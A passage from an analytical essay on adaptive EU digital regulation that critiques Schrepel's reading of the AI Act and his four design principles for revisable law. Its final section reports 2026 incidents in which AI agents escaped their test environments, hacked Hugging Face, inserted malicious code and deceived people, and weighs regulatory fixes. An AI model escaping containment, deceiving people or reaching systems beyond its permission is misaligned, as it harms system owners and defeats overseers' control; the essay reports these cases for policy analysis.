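Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also write that the evidence needed to improve the Act comes largely from the companies that build, test and use AI systems. National authorities and EU bodies are supposed to collect it and pass it to the Commission, but the Act gives them no clear technical basis for doing this on a large scale. The paper recommends shared technical environments for testing AI systems, so that results from different companies can be compared. This supports Schrepel's emphasis on machine-readable data, since more advisory bodies will not help much if they receive incompatible reports.

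The study has led to two quite different summaries of the Act. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite it when they call the AI Act potentially one of the most adaptive EU digital laws. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel writes that the Act shows the limits of adaptive capacity as much as the other laws do. Both can be true, because the first compares the Act with seven other laws and the second compares it with Schrepel's ideal. But Schrepel's article makes the Act look more rigid than it is, partly by misreporting some of its provisions.

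### Errors in the legal readings

The clearest mistake concerns the list of high-risk uses. Schrepel writes in the short article that Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses to the list "but not to remove them", although Article 7(3) gives it the power to remove them. The Commission kept this power after the July 2026 amendment, as the later text in *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III* shows, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) includes it among the Commission's delegated powers.

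The Commission can remove a system from the list only if the system no longer poses any significant risk and deleting it would not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. The Commission may therefore find it harder to shorten the list than to lengthen it. That would be a reasonable criticism, but it differs from the claim that the Commission lacks the power to remove systems.

Under Article 112(10), the Commission "shall, if necessary, submit appropriate proposals to amend this Regulation". Schrepel writes instead that the Commission "may" propose revisions in response to new technology or risks, and that the absence of "shall" is decisive. The Commission does have a duty to propose amendments, but it decides for itself when they are necessary, with no threshold or deadline. His conclusion that the clause leaves much to political convenience therefore mostly holds.

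He makes a similar mistake about reviews in general when he claims that phrases such as "where appropriate" make mandatory reviews optional in six of the laws. In the AI Act, the report is compulsory, and the phrase applies to the legislative proposal that may accompany it, so only acting on the findings is optional. The review clauses of the Data Governance Act and the Digital Services Act work the same way.

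His third error is to say that delegated acts under the AI Act can modify only its annexes. The Commission can also use them to change the computing threshold for general-purpose models, which is in the main text. Article 51(3) requires it to update the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The short article recommends letting "model size triggers" and "compute limits" change through secondary instruments, which the Act already allows.

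Such a change can also be fairly quick. Under the amended Act, a delegated act takes effect if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The July 2026 amendment widened these powers. The Commission must now specify by delegated act which duties on high-risk AI in certain regulated products may be limited because other EU laws protect people equally well. But the definition of an AI system can still change only through full legislation, as Schrepel says.

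Article 90 qualifies his statement that no independent agency "can pull the trigger". A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then investigate and apply the stricter duties to that model. This starts enforcement, not a revision of the law, so his statement is still literally true. But repeated alerts about models below the threshold would be good evidence that the threshold was too high.

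Schrepel argues that the review clauses of the Chips Act and the Cyber Resilience Act confine adaptation to delegated and implementing acts, because they do not empower the Commission to propose amendments. But the Commission does not need such a clause, since its right to propose laws comes from the treaties. Schrepel also contradicts himself, because elsewhere in the study he lists the same Chips Act clause among those that leave legislators free to change anything.

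### How much the method can show

None of these errors overturns the general finding that the Commission controls revision and receives little usable data, but they raise the question of how reliable the coding is. Schrepel is the sole author and mentions no second coder and no rules for borderline cases. A second lawyer coding the same texts independently would probably have caught the mistake about Article 7.

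The criteria leave plenty of room for judgement. Schrepel writes that the Cyber Resilience Act goes furthest in formalising consultation, and later that the AI Act is the most comprehensive on stakeholder engagement. In the short article, he first counts two laws with machine-readable reporting, then writes that only the Digital Services Act has it. He does not weight the criteria or give overall scores, so the study does not really rank the laws, and calling the AI Act one of the most adaptive is mostly an impression.

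It is also uncertain whether such provisions predict actual revision. A direct test would count how often each law has changed, how quickly, and on what evidence. The AI Act offers only one substantial case so far, and it gives the criteria little support. Legislators based the July 2026 amendment on the EU treaty's general power to regulate the internal market, which they could have used even if the Act had no review clause.

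Schrepel blames the laws' shortcomings on the neoclassical economics behind them, which assumes that technology develops predictably. The study provides little evidence for this because he coded the texts of the laws, not their drafters' reasoning. The EU treaties explain at least two of the patterns more simply, since they give the Commission a near-monopoly on proposing laws and limit delegated acts to non-essential elements, whatever the drafters believed about markets.

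A wider sample would help separate these explanations. Schrepel calls the AI Act's combination of annual and longer reviews arguably unprecedented in EU digital regulation, but he coded no law from before 2022. Adding older laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, would show whether EU law is becoming more adaptive. Adding laws from countries where agencies can rewrite their own rules would show whether letting more bodies start revisions improves the revisions or only increases their number.

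## Four principles for adaptive rules, and the objections to them

Schrepel proposes four design principles to address the gaps he found in the eight laws: a modular structure, distributed sensing, plural triggers and institutional memory. In order, they cover which parts of a law can change, how officials learn that a change is due, who can start a review, and how officials keep what they have learned. He offers them as foundations for drafting and does not claim they are a complete blueprint.

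### A stable core and quickly revised details

In a modular law, legislators would state which provisions are essential. Core definitions and fundamental-rights protections would stay stable, and only Parliament and the Council could change them. Technical standards and operating procedures would change faster, through Commission measures. For AI, *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* puts liability rules in the stable layer and computing limits and risk-assessment methods in the fast one. Schrepel takes the idea partly from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who argued in 1962 that a system made of semi-independent parts can change one part without disrupting the rest.

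EU law already imposes much of this division, because Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits delegated acts to the non-essential elements of a law. Legislators cannot make an element non-essential just by labelling it so. In 2012 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled a Council decision on patrols at sea borders and held that whether an element is essential depends on objective factors that judges can review. Schrepel also lists implementing acts among the fast instruments, but these cannot amend a law.

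This leaves little room to change core definitions. Schrepel complains that the AI Act's definition of an AI system is frozen, and he wants even fundamental concepts to evolve under stricter safeguards. But he also says that only legislators should change essential elements, which is how the AI Act works now. Without a new law, the Commission can publish guidelines on how it reads the definition, though these do not bind the courts. Legislators could also keep a definition general and move the changeable detail into an annex. The Commission took this more modular approach in its 2021 draft of the AI Act, which defined AI partly through an annex of techniques that the Commission could update by delegated act. Parliament and the Council dropped the annex.

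The line between principle and detail is also political. The seemingly technical computing threshold for general-purpose models helps decide which companies carry the heaviest duties. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act that changes the threshold, but they have less influence over such an act than over a law they write themselves.

### Continuous, machine-readable data

Distributed sensing would replace occasional written reports with a steady flow of data. Regulators would have to collect data on all the main functions of a law, companies would report in formats that software can process, and in fast-moving markets the data would arrive in real time. Schrepel proposes that providers of high-risk AI systems keep an interface open to national authorities, who could then see performance figures and incident rates directly. He also argues that demanding reports officials have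 no means of processing puts a disproportionate burden on companies, which EU law forbids.

Companies that know which figures trigger a rule change can manipulate them. Schrepel suggests that officials ease small firms' duties once compliance costs exceed a set share of revenue. Suppose the limit is 5% and the average small firm spends €90,000 of its €2 million revenue on compliance, or 4.5%. If firms book another €20,000 of ordinary engineering work as compliance, the share rises to 5.5% and the duties ease. With incident counts, companies gain by keeping the figure low, which they can do by classing incidents as minor. Schrepel expects companies to bend rules, but he proposes no specific check on the data they supply. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* treats such reactions as a separate category of risk and recommends that regulators try to prevent circumvention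 and also prepare to cope with it.

Schrepel himself raises the problem that innovation prevented by a rule, such as a company that was never founded, leaves no data. He suggests comparing countries with stricter and looser rules, asking entrepreneurs and investors about abandoned projects, and watching what companies do in sandboxes that suspend some requirements. He accepts that these methods only reduce the problem. Countries differ in much besides their rules, entrepreneurs may blame regulation for projects that would have failed anyway, and companies volunteer for sandboxes, so those observed may not be typical.

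He concludes that adaptive systems will tend to miss stifled innovation. But prevented harm is just as invisible, because the accident never happens, while compliance costs are easy to report. Continuous data could therefore lead officials to loosen rules that work.

Some evidence does not fit into a data feed. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, the later version of their paper on the AI Act, reject the view that only numbers and thresholds are useful evidence. They also value what a company and a regulator work out together in a sandbox, such as what sufficient human oversight means for a recruitment system, and the exit report that records it. Such reports are slow to produce, but they can show why a rule fails, which an incident count usually can't.

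### More ways to start a review

Schrepel wants to end the Commission's monopoly on starting revisions. He proposes several independent triggers:

| Trigger | Schrepel's examples |
|---|---|
| Indicators | Compliance costs, harmful incidents, market concentration or rates of innovation cross a set level |
| Calendar | Every year for technical annexes, every three years for operating rules, every five years for the core |
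| Emergencies | A new technology transforms a market, or a failure of the rules creates an immediate risk |
| Petitions | Member states with at least 35% of the EU population report that a law is failing in practice |

A review would be compulsory whenever an indicator crossed its threshold. After each scheduled review, regulators would have to propose changes or give reasons for keeping the rules as they are. This duty matters more than the review dates, since Schrepel's interval for a law's core is five years, longer than the AI Act's four-year interval, which he calls "glacial".

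The 35% figure is close to the share of population that can block a vote in the Council, and it favours large states. On 2025 population figures, Germany and France together have about 34%, so they would need one partner. The 22 states outside the five largest also have about 34% between them, so they could not petition even if they all agreed. Under the Digital Markets Act, three member states of any size can already ask for an investigation.

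Automatic triggers can also go off by accident. Suppose each of the eight laws has ten indicators, and each indicator has a one in ten chance per year of crossing its threshold through ordinary fluctuation. The laws would then produce an average of eight needless reviews a year. Higher thresholds would reduce that number but also delay the reviews that are needed.

The Commission may have trouble handling them. Its unit for evaluating AI models had 36 staff when its new enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Schrepel would also let national agencies start reviews. There may be about 2,000 of these agencies, based on the law firm CMS's note *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. If only 1% of them asked for a review each year, the Commission would receive about 20 requests.

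Schrepel claims that plural triggers prevent capture, where companies come to control the rules meant for them. Plural triggers make it harder to suppress a review, since a company would have to win over every body that could start one. But a company that wants a review needs to persuade only one of them. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the American law professor Dickinson (2026) argues that large technology firms shape technology-specific rules because they gain a great deal from doing so, while everyone else loses only a little each. Frequent reviews would give these firms more opportunities, and small groups don't have the resources to attend every one. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, also favours more adaptive law but warns that waiting too long creates new billionaires who can capture later rule-making. That is a reason not to leave the most important decisions to later revisions.

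Schrepel's recent work on enforcement seems at first to support the opposite view. In *Heeere's the Digital Fairness Act!* (2026), he criticises a consumer law that the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. He counts six routes for enforcing its article on addictive design, with 88 public bodies on the national routes alone, from one in Estonia to seven in Portugal. He fears that companies will abandon lawful practices if they cannot tell which rule applies or who enforces it. A month earlier, in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (2026), he argued that national enforcement now tests the EU's single market more than national rules do.

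The two positions are compatible, because asking for a review is different from enforcing a rule. Many authorities could report problems while one body decides what to do about them. But letting many authorities trigger reviews would work less well if enforcement were fragmented. Authorities that interpret the same article differently will report different failures, and the Commission would have to work out whether the rule or its enforcement was at fault.

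### Expert boards and a coordinating body

Schrepel's last principle is that regulators should remember what they have tried. Each major law would have an expert board that collects evidence on how it works. In his example, a board for the Digital Markets Act would combine companies' quarterly reports, keep a public log of enforcement and assess each year whether the duties on gatekeepers have the intended effect. A public record would list every change to a rule, what triggered it, the views of those consulted and the reasons for the decision.

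He thinks this is especially important for laws that ban conduct in advance. In ordinary competition law, each court case adds evidence about markets and remedies. If the Digital Markets Act stops the conduct before it does harm, there are fewer cases and officials learn less, unless someone records the law's effects another way.

EU law limits what such boards could decide. Schrepel wants the board for the Digital Markets Act to issue "binding recommendations", but under Article 288 of the same treaty, recommendations have no binding force. A board could not compel the Commission to propose a law, or Parliament and the Council to pass one. Since its *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has refused to let EU institutions give wide discretion to outside bodies. In 2014, however, it accepted that an agency may take binding decisions within precise limits.

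DORA, one of the eight laws, already contains a more realistic model. The EU's financial supervisory agencies draft detailed technical standards, which the Commission then adopts. Before changing a draft, the Commission must send it back with an explanation. Boards with this role could influence the details of digital law without needing powers that they can't have under the treaties.

Schrepel would place a European Coordination Board above these boards, with members from the AI Office and the expert bodies of other digital laws. It would look for conflicts between laws and publish a joint review every three years, but have no regulatory powers. The EU does need such coordination. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Europe’s Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, count 171 EU digital laws, which 315 bodies enforce under 597 overlapping mandates. TikTok's recommendation system alone falls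 under four laws with different regulators and conflicting deadlines. But a board without powers would add another body to the 315, and its reports would help only if the Commission had to answer them.

### Who has criticised the approach

Schrepel's principles have drawn little direct criticism, perhaps because the full article appeared only in 2026, and no one appears to have rejected them by name in print. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues come closest to disagreeing, but they cite him with approval and differ mainly on what counts as evidence and how much legal uncertainty is useful. Dickinson criticises technology-specific law in general. Schrepel himself raises the objections about lost innovation, small firms and whether to regulate at all. The limits on delegation and expert boards follow from the EU treaties and would apply to any similar proposal.

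### Legal certainty and small firms

Companies need to know what the law requires, which is harder if it keeps changing. Schrepel replies that the law can change and still provide legal certainty. He reads the Court of Justice as requiring that people be able to know the extent of their obligations, and argues that they can if the law sets out in advance when reviews take place, what starts them and which procedure follows. He compares this to traffic lights in Amsterdam whose sensors detect waiting cyclists and adjust the timing. Cyclists still know what a red light means, though many never notice the adjustments.

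The comparison leaves out investment. A cyclist needs to know the colour of the light only on reaching it, but a company that spends two years developing a medical AI system needs to know at the start which rules will apply at the end. It cannot learn this from a published review date. Long transition periods would help, but they would also slow the response Schrepel wants.

Other scholars disagree about how much uncertainty is acceptable. Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2024), in *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act*, consider flexibility unavoidable in AI law but worry that the loss of predictability will weaken trust in the law. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues think some uncertainty is necessary, within reasonable bounds, because it makes companies and regulators work out what an abstract duty means in practice. They warn against settling the details too early. This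 may be right for regulators, but companies bear the burden of the uncertainty while those details are worked out.

Small firms have the most trouble following changes because they often lack legal departments. Schrepel answers that outdated rules cost them money too, and that legislators can give them exemptions, simpler forms and more time. He also argues that static rules rarely loosen, whereas adaptive ones can loosen or tighten. The July 2026 amendment is a counterexample, since legislators used the ordinary procedure to postpone and soften duties. Exemptions also conflict with his wish for more data, because regulators learn less about the companies they most want to protect if those companies don't have to report.

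### Whether to regulate, and who bears the risk

Dickinson thinks legislators should do much less. He says people first marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it, as they did with the printing press and comic books long before ChatGPT. He thinks judges can deal with most AI problems case by case, using general law on fraud, contracts and liability for harm. Schrepel cites Dickinson's article and concedes that early regulation, even if adaptive, may stifle useful innovation. But he replies that European legislators are going to regulate digital markets anyway, so he asks how they can do it better.

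That answer is reasonable for the EU, but it does not address Dickinson's point about ossification. In the United States, legislators and courts added so many procedural steps to rulemaking that agencies became reluctant to revise their rules and turned to informal guidance instead. Schrepel's system would require consultation, impact assessments, written reasons and public records for each change. Each step is sensible, but together they could make revision so laborious that officials avoid it.

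Adaptive rules also raise the question of who bears the risk while regulators learn. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes the AI Act as an infrastructure for experiments that helps determine who carries the uncertainty of new technology. If officials loosen a rule on recruitment software to see what happens, job applicants bear the risk without being asked for their consent. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), another application of complexity science, describes introducing rules and adjusting them later, without first simulating how people will respond, as an "uncontrolled experiment". Fixed rules are experiments too, and often nobody records their results. But regulators who change rules to learn have a stronger duty to limit the harm and to compensate people who suffer it, and Schrepel's principles include neither safeguard.

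### Harm that comes before feedback

Feedback is of little use if it arrives after the harm has become irreversible. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, draw on much the same science as Schrepel but put more weight on early intervention. They argue that failures in connected systems can spread from one part to the next, so the harm from delay multiplies while the burden of precautions often only adds up. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best when officials still know little about the disease.

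Invented figures show how the argument works. Suppose that officials suspect a fault is spreading. If they are right, it has done €10 million of damage so far, and the damage doubles every month. After six months it reaches €640 million. Safeguards would stop it at €10 million but cost €1 million a month, or €6 million in all, even if there is no fault. Acting at once is then worthwhile if the probability *p* that the fault is real satisfies

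*p* × (640 − 10) > 6, or *p* > about 1%

If the damage instead grew by a steady €10 million a month, it would reach €70 million, and officials would need a probability above 10%. Kolt and colleagues therefore want regulators facing a risk that could spread quickly to act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. They consider how connected an AI system is to other systems central to this judgement, but leave the actual thresholds to later research.

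The weak point is the assumption that early precautions do little harm. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a small push at the start can decide which one wins. An early rule that favours the wrong design could therefore also do lasting harm.

Schrepel accepts in a footnote that some problems call for action in advance, and says officials should then monitor and revise the rule. This makes the two approaches compatible, but he does not say how to recognise such problems. He also wants the law to define thresholds beforehand as triggers. Kolt and colleagues note that the AI Act does not specify what evidence would add a use to the high-risk list or remove one, and they think such open standards may be preferable because no list of triggers can cover every surprise. Open standards are better suited to new dangers, but they make it easier for officials to ignore known ones than Schrepel's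 thresholds would.

### AI agents that escaped their environments

Several incidents in 2026 show what the principles could and could not do, though Schrepel does not appear to have applied them to these cases. Stan reports that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, days before the Commission's new powers began. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has also pointed to AI agents that escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people that summer. An agent could escape if, for example, a company tests its hacking skills in what is meant to be a simulation but mistakenly leaves it connected to the internet.

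The AI Act may not cover such a test. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a supposed simulation that reaches the internet is exempt. The argument for exemption is weaker if the model is already on sale.

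A modular structure would not allow the exemption to be fixed quickly. It determines what the Act covers, so it is very probably an essential element, which only legislators can change. The Commission could at most publish guidelines on what counts as real-world testing.

Distributed sensing would help only if it covered laboratory testing. Schrepel's open interfaces would show how high-risk systems perform in use, but not what happens in tests before release. If the exemption applies, companies may not have to report under the Act, and regulators would depend on what companies choose to disclose.

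An emergency trigger would be more useful. The exemption has no scheduled review before the Act's general evaluation in 2029. A clause requiring a review whenever an AI agent enters an outside system without permission would have triggered one in the summer of 2026. A coordinating body could then have brought together the authorities for AI, cybersecurity and data protection, since such a break-in can concern all three.

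Even so, the review would have begun after the break-in. Kolt and colleagues' reasoning supports a different rule, which would require a company to show that its test environment is sealed before it runs an agent capable of hacking. Such a rule would have targeted the configuration error in Anthropic's tests.
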